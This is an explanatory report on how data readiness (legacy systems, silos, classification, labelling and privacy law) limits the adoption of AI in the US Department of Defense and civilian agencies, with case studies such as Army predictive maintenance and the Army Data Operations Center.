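# Data readiness and the speed of AI adoption in governments and militaries

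## What data readiness means and why it could slow AI in the state

Data readiness is the degree to which an organisation can find its data, obtain it lawfully, understand it and trust it for a particular use of artificial intelligence (AI). It matters for governments and armed forces because they hold vast collections of records, from tax returns and medical files to decades of equipment repairs. Much of this material is in one office's files, on secret networks, in obsolete software, or in a form that programs cannot learn from. Officials have argued for years that this slows the state's use of AI. David Norquist, then deputy head of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War), wrote that the department's success with AI depends on data, as Nextgov reported in *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020). How far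 this is true depends on the kind of AI.

### A model that predicts which trucks will break down

If an army can't forecast which of its trucks will break down in the next month, its mechanics must either repair a truck after it fails or replace parts on a fixed schedule, such as a new tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever state the old one is in. Predictive maintenance uses data on each vehicle to judge when a part is about to fail, so that mechanics can replace it shortly before. Commercial truck fleets already do this. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives industry figures of 20% fewer roadside breakdowns and savings of $2,000 to $12,500 per truck per year. Because these figures come from the industry itself, they may overstate the benefits.

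The model learns from a table in which each row describes one truck on one past day. Most of the columns, together called *x*, hold facts that the army had on that day, such as the truck's age, its miles since the last service, its earlier repairs and the terrain it was working in. The last column, *y*, is 1 if (for instance) the alternator failed within the following 30 days, and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimate of P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability of failure given the facts, fits the past rows well. Engineers then check the model on rows they held back from training. If it passes, they feed in today's facts for every truck and send the riskiest ones to the workshop.

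The hard part is filling in the table. Suppose the repair records are in an old logistics system, each unit keeps its own mileage records, mechanics described the causes of failure in their own words, and the trucks' deployment locations are secret. This army is imaginary, but the US Army has had problems similar to most of these.

### Four obstacles, and the act that removes each

The old logistics system is a *legacy system*: software or hardware still in use that is out of support, or very hard to change or connect to. It may show a clerk one truck's repair history on a screen but have no way to send a million such histories to another program. The obstacle is technical, since nobody is refusing to share the records and they aren't secret. Someone has to write software that extracts and converts them, or replace the system. Army aircraft officials described a similar hardware problem to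 GAO's auditors. They had no solution for the obsolete memory cards that carry data off aircraft sensors, and too few portable computers for the transfers. Data can sometimes be extracted without replacing the system, though. The U.S. Army's *The Future of Readiness* describes a cloud environment, running since July 2025, that holds a copy of 12 years of transactions from GCSS-Army, the Army's system for recording maintenance and supply. Analysts are using the copy to build AI forecasts of fleet readiness.

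The mileage logs are a *silo*, a body of data that its owner can use but others in the same government cannot, because they have no connection to it, have no right to use it, or cannot get the owner to share it. To remove a silo, the owner or someone who outranks the owner has to decide to let others in, and then they have to be connected to the data. The Pentagon's data-access order of January 2026 is one such decision. Data can still be hard to use once others have access to it. *Stryker Ready* (Platz and Gilbert, 2024) describes a team of soldiers who set out to forecast the readiness of a whole brigade's armoured vehicles. The brigade's battalions had recorded their training in such different ways that the team ended up working with only one battalion.

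The deployment locations raise the problem of *classification*, the legal marking of information by the harm its disclosure would do. The marking determines who may see the information and which network it may be stored on. Unlike the other obstacles, classification is deliberate. It is meant to keep secret locations off the ordinary network, even when the data's owner is willing to share them and the software is modern. An official with the proper authority could lower the marking. Engineers could instead build the model on the secret network, but they would then need a way to get its forecasts to mechanics who may have no access to that network. They could also replace the location with something vaguer, such as a climate zone, if security officials agree that this reveals nothing sensitive.

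Markings below classification also limit the sharing of information. GAO's public report on Army and Marine Corps ground vehicles omits whatever the Pentagon deemed "controlled unclassified information", which is restricted but not secret.

The remaining problem is that mechanics describe the same fault in different words. One may write "alternator bad", another "won't charge", and a third "no start, see remarks". *Labelled data* consists of examples to which people have attached the right answer, and for the truck model the label is the column *y*. *Text Classification and Tagging of United States Army Ground Vehicle Fault Descriptions*, by Hansen, Coleman and colleagues at the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, describes this problem in 161,864 maintenance records. The kind of model they wanted needs a fixed list of fault categories, but the records contained free text. Sorting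 them by hand worked but took far too long. The team therefore wrote software that learned which words mechanics use in similar contexts, grouped near-synonyms of terms such as "alternator", and tagged any record containing at least one word from the group. This rule is crude, since a record that mentions an alternator only in passing would presumably be tagged too.

In later work at the same centre, *Evaluation and Assessment of DoD Maintenance Records Using Natural Language Processing*, Seale (2021) reported that after people had labelled about 10% of the maintenance logs, software could assign three labels (component, type of maintenance and cause) with 93% accuracy. Software can therefore do much of the labelling, though in this case it started from logs that people had labelled.

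All four obstacles look much the same to an analyst, who requests data and gets no usable table back, but they need different fixes. A general can open the silos by ordering every unit to share its records. That order still leaves the export software unwritten, the security markings in place and the meaning of "see remarks" unexplained.

Removing all four would not make the records accurate either. In *Dirty Data*, Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026), all data scientists and Army captains, examined the odometer histories of 4,097 Army bulldozers. They judged over 82% of the 196,516 observations useless, and about 62% of the machines had obvious anomalies, such as odometers that ran backwards. The labour records were little better. In a typical month, more than half of the entries listed 6 or 12 minutes for a maintenance task. Most entries for hands-on repair were under an hour, even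 for jobs that the technical manuals expect to take several. Callahan and colleagues blame incentives, because the soldiers who type in the numbers gain nothing from accuracy and get into trouble for leaving the field blank. A data-sharing order would not change those incentives. They recommend giving soldiers tools that benefit them when they enter accurate data, and automating whatever a person doesn't need to type.

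### Ready for what?

*Stryker Ready* and *Dirty Data* both draw on GCSS-Army. Callahan and colleagues conclude that the Army's maintenance data cannot sustain prediction across the organisation, while Platz and Gilbert report a successful forecast. These findings can both hold because the two teams had different aims. Platz and Gilbert's team forecast a battalion's overall equipment readiness over the next 30 days, not which vehicle would fail. It used two years of daily maintenance counts and a training record that showed little more than whether the vehicles were in use that day. Prophet, a free forecasting program from Meta, was the most accurate of the tools the team tried. One battalion over one month is thin evidence, but it is quite possible that a daily count of broken vehicles is good enough for that forecast while the odometer readings are too poor to predict the failure of a particular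 alternator.

Data can therefore be judged ready only for a particular use, and a different use can have completely different requirements. Three kinds of AI in the same truck workshop illustrate this.

An *assistant* is a general chatbot that works on what the user types or uploads, with no link to the organisation's records. For example, a mechanic might describe a grinding noise and ask for likely causes. The assistant needs no data from the organisation, because its developer trained it on other material before the army used it. Of the four obstacles, only classification still applies, since the mechanic may not paste secret text into a chatbot on an ordinary network. This is a large part of why chatbots could spread through the Pentagon without anyone first fixing its records.

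An *integrated system* is AI connected to an organisation's records or sensors and built into a working process. In the workshop, it would look up the truck's repair history, check whether the depot has the part and draft the order. Such a system needs access to data and working connections, so silos, classification and legacy software all get in its way. It often doesn't need labelled training examples, because a general language model can read the mechanics' prose as written, although its testers will want some cases with known answers. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. To place the order itself, it would also need permission to change records.

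A *model trained for a special task*, such as the breakdown predictor, needs many labelled examples and access to the records during training. If anyone is to act on its forecasts, it also needs live connections afterwards. Of the three uses, only this one runs into every obstacle, so it is useful for explaining the obstacles but not representative of AI in general.

### Two ways of grading data

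The best-known scale for data readiness comes from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. His paper *Data Readiness Levels* (2017) borrows the idea from NASA's technology readiness levels, a numbered scale for the maturity of equipment. It proposes three bands, with projects starting in band C and working up to band A.

Band C is about access. Its lowest level, C4, covers what Lawrence calls hearsay data, as when someone says, "The sales department should have a record of that." By C1, analysts can load the data into their software and have settled the legal and ethical questions. Band B is about faithfulness, which includes whether the entries match what they are supposed to record, how people marked missing values, and whether they used consistent units. At B1, the analyst knows the data's limits. Band A is about fitness for a stated task, and it includes any annotation by human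 experts. Data can't be placed in band A without a task, and Lawrence points out that one data set can be at A1 for one question and at B1 for another.

The truck data has problems in every band of the scale. Silos, classification and legacy systems keep data in band C. Odometers that run backwards are a band B problem. Missing labels are a band A problem, which suggests that a project may well discover the shortage of labels only after it has paid for access and cleaning.

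The only case Lawrence measured was putting the records of 3,198 published conference papers into a form that analysts could load, which moved them from C4 to C1. All the records were already electronic, and none raised privacy or ownership issues. Lawrence planned to do the work in spare weekend hours, but it took about six working days. One case is not enough to estimate how long such work usually takes, but an army's repair history is far larger, and in the truck example some of the data that must be combined with it is secret.

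Data can also move back down the scale. Lawrence warns that joining two data sets means both must be checked again, because the combination may reveal what neither did alone. Linking medical records to other files, for example, can make the patients identifiable. The truck table carries the same risk, since mileage joined to repair sites and dates could show where a unit is and how worn its vehicles are. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) adds that analysts who find a privacy problem midway may have to return the data to band C.

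The Pentagon's 2020 Data Strategy set out its grading scheme as seven goals, which officials shorten to VAULTIS. The truck column below is an illustration.

| Goal | What it requires | How the truck data could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can locate the data | Nobody outside the unit has heard of its mileage log |
| Accessible | Users can retrieve it | The logistics system has no export function |
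| Understandable | Users can find descriptions of its content and context | A fault code has no key |
| Linked | Users can exploit the relationships between data | Repair and mileage records identify trucks by different numbers |
| Trustworthy | Users can be confident in it when they make decisions | Mileage falls from one week to the next |
| Interoperable | Producers and users share a common representation | Each battalion has its own way of recording training |
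| Secure | Users know it is safe from unauthorised use and manipulation | The joined table exposes a deployment |

Nextgov noted at the time that the strategy gave little detail on how the department would carry it out. Its successor, the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), kept the seven goals and added test questions for each.

The two schemes cover much of the same ground, but they differ on the point that matters most for the truck model. The seven goals describe good data for the whole department, without naming a task or requiring a record of the right answers. One test question under "understandable" is whether data are "labeled and formatted appropriately", but it sits next to one about metadata and seems to mean descriptive tags. An office could therefore meet all seven goals and still have no column *y*. The 2023 appendix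 closes some of the gap by basing data quality on users' needs and including the question of whether the error in a data set is tolerable for its specified purpose, which is close to Lawrence's band A.

The 2023 strategy also contains the plainest official statement that data comes first. Its "AI Hierarchy of Needs" is a pyramid with quality data at the base, analytics and metrics in the middle and "Responsible AI" at the top. The strategy argues that all analytic and AI capabilities require trusted, high-quality data. This is true of the breakdown predictor but not of the mechanic's chatbot, or at least the data the chatbot needs is not the army's.

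The blanket claim probably reflects when it was made. Commercial chatbots did not yet meet the Pentagon's standards when it released the strategy in November 2023, as Robertson and Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*. The language models that its deputy head, Kathleen Hicks, spoke of at the launch had been trained by parts of the department on its own data. Officials also did not mean that everyone should finish the base of the pyramid before starting on the top. The strategy gives the example of a user who asks for an advanced model and gets a simple dashboard in the meantime, on the theory that data improves with use.

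### Access, use and integration

The claim that poor data slows adoption depends on what counts as adoption. Three common measures can lead to different conclusions: *access* is the number of people who may open a tool, *use* is the number who work with it regularly, and *integration* is the number of processes that run on it. User counts for the Pentagon's chatbots, even large ones, measure access or use and give little information about integration.

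Predictive maintenance shows how wide the gap can be between having a technology and using it. GAO found that by 2022 the Army had fitted all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with the necessary technology, but it did not regularly replace parts on any of its aircraft based on forecasts. In the Navy's first shipboard demonstration, the crew ignored the system's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After engineers corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, sailors acted on more of the prompts.

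The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) defines predictive maintenance as "fully implemented" when crews regularly replace parts based on forecasts, outside any test or pilot. By that standard, no weapon system had predictive maintenance 20 years after the Pentagon's first policy on the subject.

Poor data was one of several obstacles to predictive maintenance that officials described to auditors. A Pentagon maintenance official told the Inspector General's auditors that a lack of quality data was one of the main things holding the work back, and Air Force officials complained of incomplete and inaccurate records. GAO's auditors heard about older information systems and trouble transferring data, but also about problems unrelated to data. Maintenance crews were short of people, and mechanics did not like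 to remove parts that still worked. For the KC-135 tanker, the Air Force had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance, and crews need spares to act on a forecast.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2024 the Army told GAO that it expected its first formally funded predictive-maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027, and by January 2026 it had sent no further update. In May 2026 the Army Applications Laboratory's *Predictive Sustainment Real-Time Data* (2026) asked companies for help and blamed "delayed, manual reporting" for the Army's inability to forecast its maintenance and supply needs. The laboratory was seeking sensors, so it had some reason to blame reporting, but it also told applicants explicitly that it was not looking for prediction software.

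## Silos: data that exists but cannot be reached

Better sensors would give the Army more records, but each record would still belong to some office, and other offices might be unable to reach it. A single request for data can run into all three causes of a silo: the systems aren't connected, the requester has no right to the data, and the owner is unwilling to share it.

### Why data stays with its owner

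Programs usually exchange data through an *application programming interface* (API), a defined way for one program to request data from another. If the owner's system has no API, or a firewall blocks it, the data stays where it is, even if the owner is willing to share it. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the Pentagon, spoke with almost 100 data leaders across the department for *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024). The board concluded that too many systems near the front line had no API. One person told the board that the fastest way to move a large data set was sometimes still to mail it.

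Contracts are a less obvious cause of silos. The board found that the Pentagon often lacks the rights to combine data from software it subscribes to or from systems it builds with companies. Suppliers have little reason to grant those rights, since opening a system to others often only reduces their revenue. Officers cannot order this kind of silo opened, so the Pentagon has to negotiate the rights or Congress has to require them. The board wanted Congress to require data-rights terms in all of the department's agreements with vendors. For records about citizens, the barrier is usually a statute.

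Owners who could share data often choose not to, and their reasons aren't necessarily bad. An officer has to answer for a leak but gets little in return when the data helps another unit. The board described "an institutional bias toward systems security and data hoarding". It also quoted a member of the armed forces whose team collected ideas from the ranks. When airmen proposed an app, security staff would ask what would happen if the Russians got into the database, and everyone would go back to pen and paper. The question is fair, but the security staff lose nothing by saying no.

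### Following one request

An Army division sometimes needs data about maritime shipping, which is outside the Army's normal business. David Markowitz, the Army's chief data and analytics officer, gave this example in Federal News Network's *Army unleashes ‘master data brokers’ to break down sharing obstacles* (2026).

The division's small data team starts by finding out who has the data, which might be the Navy or one of the defence agencies that belong to no service. Markowitz said that even for weather forecasts, the right source is sometimes the Air Force and sometimes the Army's own intelligence staff. A team without a catalogue has to ask around, and people told the Defense Innovation Board that they depended too much on personal connections. Lawrence's readiness scale puts data known only by word of mouth at its lowest level, hearsay.

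The team then needs permission. Much of the Pentagon's data sits in Advana, its central data repository, which the department has renamed the War Data Platform, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Officials told the Pentagon's Inspector General that Advana's data falls into more than 2,000 categories. Data stewards for each category decide what a user may see, based on the user's role and an access form on file, according to the DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army Data Operations Center is open for requests* (2026) points out that a team working across several areas of operation may have to make several requests. Each request goes to someone with no stake in the division's mission.

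Once the owner agrees, engineers have to connect the systems. The shipping data may be in a different commercial cloud from the division's software, with a firewall between them. A connection that works can also be too slow to use. During an exercise in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division's feed from the Army Intelligence Data Platform lagged so badly that it disrupted targeting. The division's data staff spent much of the exercise looking for the cause when they should have been doing other work, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside the Army’s new data operations center* (2026).

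The last step is interpretation. The team has to know, for instance, whether a gap in a ship's track means that the ship stopped or that nobody was watching it. Owners and users often leave this work to each other. The Inspector General's auditors found that Advana took in data from 387 non-financial systems without standard checks for accuracy and completeness. For the three systems the auditors examined closely, users had written their own checks. The Stryker team's mismatched training records were the same kind of problem.

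Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army's new data help centre when it opened, said that most of the frustration he saw came from "red tape", which suggests that the main delay is getting permission. Kaloostian was launching an organisation to cut red tape, so he had some reason to stress it. But the Defense Innovation Board had also called access the central obstacle two years earlier. Nobody seems to have published how long each step of getting data takes, so the evidence is testimony from frustrated users.

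The delay also depends on what the team is building. For a single analysis, someone may be able to email a file once. An integrated system needs a feed that keeps working from each source, which requires lasting permission and someone to repair the connection when the owner changes the data format.

### Orders to share

The Pentagon has been telling its offices to share data for more than 20 years. The Defense Innovation Board traced the effort through strategies from 2003 and 2007 and four more documents from between 2018 and 2023, and concluded that the department "does not need more data strategies".

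The most forceful of these documents was the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage*, a memorandum its deputy secretary issued on 5 May 2021. The first of its five "data decrees" made all of the department's data "an enterprise resource", so in principle an office could no longer treat its records as its own and would have to justify withholding them. The others dealt mostly with method. Offices were to list their data in a *federated catalogue* (each office keeps its own list in a form that others can search), provide automated interfaces, avoid tying data to particular hardware or software, and secure it properly.

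In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered offices to obey the same decrees, on stricter terms, as part of the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026).

| Subject | May 2021 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | Offices publish their data in the catalogue; no date | Offices deliver their current catalogues within 30 days |
| Refusals | The chief data officer helps to settle disputes | The refusing office must justify itself to an under secretary within seven days |
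| Access | The chief data officer has access to all the department's data | The CDAO may order the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose |
| Other rules | No general power to waive them | A monthly board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute |

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over the chief data officer's role and became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

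The Defense Innovation Board credited the 2021 memorandum's decrees with speeding up the centralisation of data management, but found them hard to put into practice across the department and blamed unfocused implementation. Part of the reason may be that the memorandum set dates for half a dozen reports to the deputy head but none for the catalogue. By January 2026 Hegseth was demanding the catalogues again, citing the 2021 memorandum as the source of the duty. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes this part of the strategy as a goal that was already four years old.

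The 30-day deadline passed on 8 February 2026. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced whether the catalogues arrived, how many offices sent one, or how complete they were. Some presumably existed already, because Hegseth asked for "current" catalogues with any available updates, but that is weak evidence that offices complied. The lack of an announcement doesn't prove that they didn't, because the department has no obvious reason to publish an inventory of its systems.

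The seven-day rule covers only refusals of the CDAO's own requests. If the Navy turned down an Army division's data team, the rule would not apply unless the CDAO took up the case. The strategy also sets no deadline for a reply, so an owner who doesn't answer has arguably not refused. Still, the rule creates a consequence for refusing, which the 2021 memorandum did not.

The services are still working out who should answer such requests. *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Marine Corps divided its data into 26 domains and named a senior officer for each. These officers must appoint stewards, who will make approved data easy to find and track its availability, quality and delay. The stewards give requesters someone to ask, and their tracking could eventually produce the measurements that the debate lacks. The order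 also requires the Marine Corps to connect all its official systems to the War Data Platform and to the Navy's equivalent, Jupiter. A direct link from a source to another application will need a waiver. This rule is meant to keep data consistent across platforms, but it adds a permission step in urgent cases, when a unit most wants a direct link.

The Inspector General's audit of May 2026 examined data that had left its silo. By May 2025 Advana held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) from 437 systems. The CDAO had connected 78 of the 387 non-financial systems without a data sharing agreement, which records what the data is, how it may be used and who must fix errors. Another system, the Global Decision Support System, began sending data in November 2021 but got no agreement until October 2024, during the audit. The owner of at least one system was not notified when transfers failed,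 because owners had to opt in to notices by following online instructions that nobody had told them about.

The auditors wanted agreements for all 78 systems at once. The official who answered for the CDAO replied that the office meant to reduce the number of systems that needed one, and would write agreements only where the sharing was unusual. Ten of the auditors' 12 recommendations remained unresolved. Requiring an agreement for every connection adds a wait, but without one there is no written record of who must catch errors in the data. The audit does not show how often such errors occur, because the auditors tested the safeguards and not the data itself.

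According to the audit, staff for the department's senior leaders could identify only "limited examples" in which those leaders routinely used Advana's non-financial data. This suggests that access alone doesn't lead people to use data.

### A help desk for data

The U.S. Army also opened the Army Data Operations Center, under Army Cyber Command, on 3 April 2026 as a 180-day trial. The Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* likens it to the 9-1-1 emergency number. Staff at division level and above can send the centre a request when they can't reach or use data. A duty team takes requests around the clock and ranks them by urgency, with real operations ahead of exercises. Engineers take over the difficult ones, and another team writes up each solution so the centre can reuse it.

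The centre works mostly as a broker. If a division needs shipping data, Markowitz explained, the centre's staff contact the Navy or a defence agency and arrange the link. The division doesn't have to search for the data, but the owner still has to agree to share it. The centre also helps indirectly with contracts by taking part in Operation Jailbreak, in which the Army asks suppliers to publish their APIs in a common marketplace so that engineers needn't return to the supplier for every change. Markowitz described this effort as still in its early stages.

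The centre received seven tickets in the first five days. By late May it had received 68, including at least one in support of the war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s new data operations center may stay ‘lean’ on people* (2026). That is about nine a week, close to the initial rate. Officials expected many more, and exercises were already bringing in a surge. The low number probably reflects how new the service was and that units below division level could not use it, though it could also mean that few units have such problems.

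The centre's staff have automated much of their own work. Chad Nash, its deputy director, said in November that AI agents and automation had been critical for such a small team (Harper, 2026, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*). The staff had turned undocumented procedures into workflows that agents run, and soldiers no longer had to fill in the forms. Nash said problems that took perhaps two months "in the beginning" now took days.

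This is the best available evidence that the state can open silos quickly, but it has serious gaps. The centre has published the number of tickets it received, but not how many it closed, how long a typical one took or how many it failed to solve. The starting figure of two months is also uncertain. At the end of May, when the centre was less than eight weeks old, Nash had said that cases took days and sometimes weeks, so the figure may describe only a few tickets from April that dragged on into June. The mix of cases may also have changed. Staff write up each solution, so a familiar problem should take less time to solve the second time, but that gain would be little guide to how long an unfamiliar problem would take.

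The centre's staff are also not typical. In May, its 25 staff were on loan from other organisations, which Kaloostian said had "committed their best people". Its offices were on loan too, and officials could not yet say what the centre would cost to run. A permanent centre with ordinary recruits and a larger workload might be slower. In November the Army extended the trial to 1 October 2027, partly to allow time to create permanent posts. The centre's director, Colonel Reginald Evans, recommended making the centre permanent, but senior leaders had not yet decided.

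If Nash's account is even roughly right, a small team that brokers access could hardly have cut delays from months to days if most data owners were determined to refuse. Much of the delay must have come from not knowing whom to ask, filling in forms and tracing faults, all of which software agents can help with. However, the requests that owners would firmly refuse may still be open, or units may never submit them, and the published figures can't rule this out.

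### Records about citizens

The Pentagon can't order another department to share its data. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said in April that the Army had had a "really difficult time on the border" exchanging information with the Department of Homeland Security. Civilian agencies have also been slow to list the data they hold. The OPEN Government Data Act became law in January 2019, but FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) reports that agencies still had several requirements for a public inventory of their data sets due at the end of September 2026.

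President Donald Trump tried to open all the civilian silos at once with Executive Order 14243 of 20 March 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It required agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records, and to withdraw or change within 30 days any internal guidance that stood in the way. It also claimed access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste and fraud, but the barriers it targeted also keep data from AI systems.

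The executive order can't override a statute, and its text limits it to what the law allows. The main statute is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent. Two of the Act's dozen or so exceptions permit much of the sharing that takes place. Employees of the agency that holds the record may see it if they need it for their duties. An agency may also share a record for a *routine use*, meaning a use that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record and that it has announced in the government's official journal. When agencies compare files by computer to decide who qualifies for benefits, a 1988 amendment generally requires a written agreement between them and a separate check before anyone loses a payment.

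The Social Security litigation was largely a dispute over the meaning of "need". Unions and a retirees' group sued after the administration placed members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, inside the Social Security Administration, which holds records on almost everyone in the country. On the day Trump signed the order, Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, temporarily barred the team from records that identify people. She held that the government had not shown why looking for fraud required access on that scale, and called the effort a "fishing expedition". Her injunction in April 2025 still let the team use anonymised data, and identifiable records if it explained in writing why it needed them. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction, so the team could see the records while the case went on. Its brief order did not define "need". In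 January 2026 government lawyers told the court that team members had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.

Tax records have stricter protection under section 6103 of the tax code, which keeps returns confidential except for listed purposes. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people under criminal investigation. Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the agreement in May because its terms stayed within the exception for criminal investigations. Immigration authorities then asked for data on about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied roughly 47,000 addresses. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the sharing in a separate case, finding that the IRS had probably not enforced the law's conditions for each request. Neither ruling was a final judgment, but together they suggest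 that an agreement to share data can be lawful even when sharing data in bulk under it is not.

Defenders of silos point out that citizens have little choice about handing over this information. The law requires people to report their income to the tax office, and they do so on the understanding that it is for tax. If the same record can lead to deportation, some immigrants will stop filing, and the government loses both the tax and the data. A joined database is also more valuable to a thief or a hostile official than any of its parts, and, as Lawrence warned about merged data sets, it can reveal things that no single file does. On this view, the separation between agencies is a safeguard that works even when the people in charge are careless or ill-intentioned.

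Keeping agencies' data separate is a crude and expensive way to protect privacy. For years the law kept the Treasury, which sends out most federal payments, from using the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths. Congress then granted it access for three years from December 2023, and the Treasury reported that it had prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments within five months. Nobody's privacy suffered much, because the Treasury only needed to know whether a payee was dead. Agencies could share far more data this way if they logged every query, returned only the answer and punished misuse.

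The reply is convincing for narrow questions like that one. It is much less convincing for open-ended access, because in the DOGE case the controls that were supposed to replace separation failed to keep the data on approved servers. The same difference applies to AI. An agency can write down and publish in advance the purpose of a model that flags payments to dead people. The Privacy Act requires the agency to be able to name the use before it shares a record, which is much harder when an agent has standing access to several departments' records and decides as it goes which ones it needs. Better APIs and more willing data owners would not remove that difficulty.

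## Classification: data that may not move

Even if the Navy agrees to share its shipping data with an Army division and engineers have built the connection, the division is not allowed to use any secret parts of the data in software that runs on an unclassified network.

Classification causes two delays. Secret data is not allowed on a company's servers, so someone has to bring the AI model to the data. Information also sometimes has to move between classification levels, for instance when a forecast made on a secret network would help a mechanic who has no clearance. The events of 2026 suggest that a model can reach secret data within months when leaders insist, but there is little sign that data can move between levels as quickly.

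### Levels, lists and networks

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets three classification levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. That harm is damage to national security for confidential information, serious damage for secret information, and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret information.

A clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see information at that level. The person must also need it for the job, a rule known as *need to know*. For the most sensitive material, officials keep lists of the people who qualify. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2025) distinguishes ordinary classified information from *sensitive compartmented information*, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and from *special access programmes*, which protect things such as unannounced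 weapons. These categories add restrictions but are not levels above top secret. An officer with a top secret clearance may not be allowed to see a special access programme whose contents are only secret.

Each kind of information has its own network.

| Information | Usual Pentagon network | Who can log on |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, including controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, which connects to the internet | Staff and approved contractors |
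| Confidential and secret | SIPRNet, which does not | People with at least a secret clearance |
| Top secret and sensitive compartmented information | JWICS | People with a top secret clearance and the right compartments |
| Special access programmes | Separate systems | People on the programme's list |

Moving a file up to a more secret network is fairly easy, since the main worry is malicious code. Moving one down is slow, because someone with the authority has to confirm that nothing in it belongs on the higher network. Automatic filters can do this for rigidly formatted data such as position reports, but a person usually has to check free text.

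Only certain senior officials may classify information in the first place. There are hundreds of them, according to an Air Force notice described in Drew Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). They write guides that list what is classified in a programme, at what level and for how long. Under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), they must review each guide at least every five years and may set a classification term of no more than 25 years.

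Anyone who writes from classified material carries its markings over into the new document, which is called *derivative classification*. A writer for ClearanceJobs who handles clearance cases reports that many clearance holders have never heard the term or can't explain it. An AI system that drafts reports from secret sources would have to apply the same rules to every paragraph, and it would repeat any mistakes in the sources' markings.

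### Bringing a model to secret data

Most people use a commercial chatbot by sending text over the internet to the company's servers, but officials may not do this with classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), which covers the whole federal government, bars staff from entering such information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment without the right accreditation.

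The first step is therefore *hosting*, which means putting a copy of the model in a data centre on the classified network. The copy consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. The data centre needs its own AI chips, and the model's developer rarely owns such a facility. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which supplied the secure software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the cloud (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most…*).

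The next step is *security approval*. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the hosting infrastructure needs an *authorization to operate*, a senior official's signed decision that the remaining risks are acceptable, while the model needs only an assessment. Security staff record where the model came from, how its developer trained it and how it performed in scans and tests, and add this evidence to the host's file. Adding a model to an approved host therefore usually requires no new authorization, although the official can insist on one.

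The same guide requires a written agreement whenever an AI system exchanges data with a system outside its security boundary. An assistant that reads only what users paste into it may need no such agreement, while an integrated system that draws on ten databases may need several, in addition to the data-sharing agreements that already slow access to siloed data.

The people who install, monitor and repair the model need security clearances because they can see what users ask it, and many of a company's best engineers won't have them. Cleared staff also can't simply send an error log to headquarters for help, because the log may contain secrets.

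*Updates* are the last step, and they continue for as long as the model is in use. A company can change its model overnight for every customer on the internet, but on an isolated network, cleared staff must bring in each new version as a file and scan it. If the scan finds a serious flaw in the hosting software, administrators fix it and the model's team tests the model again in case the repair broke something. Staff must also properly destroy retired versions, including the weights and test results.

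### Why harmless records can add up to a secret

Records that are unclassified on their own can become classified when combined, which officials call *classification by compilation*. Suppose one unclassified file lists how many trucks each battalion has, another lists the trucks waiting for parts, and a third lists which battalion will deploy next. Anyone who joins them learns how much of the deploying force can move, which a commander would want to keep from an enemy. The officials who write classification guides are supposed to decide in advance which combinations are classified and list them.

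Preventing unclassified files from being combined into secret information was easier when joining them took an analyst several days. An AI system with access to hundreds of unclassified databases can combine them to answer an ordinary question, and nobody can list every dangerous combination beforehand. The system might then display a secret answer on a computer that isn't approved for secret information.

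Checking a model's answers against a more highly classified system can itself reveal secrets. A blog post from Canisius University describes a hypothetical model on the secret network whose answers go to a top secret model for review. If the reviewing model replies that an answer contains top secret information, that reply confirms the secret. The lower model would then count as top secret, and staff would have to take it offline and clean the machine.

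### Training on secrets

A model can use secret data without being trained on it. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a protected library for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model uses the passages to write its answer without any change to its weights, and the system can then delete the exchange.

This preserves need-to-know restrictions as long as the library contains only what the user is allowed to see. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs a company that prepares documents for such libraries, gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. The analyst's library would hold reports on Iraq but nothing about spies in China, so no question could extract the spies' names.

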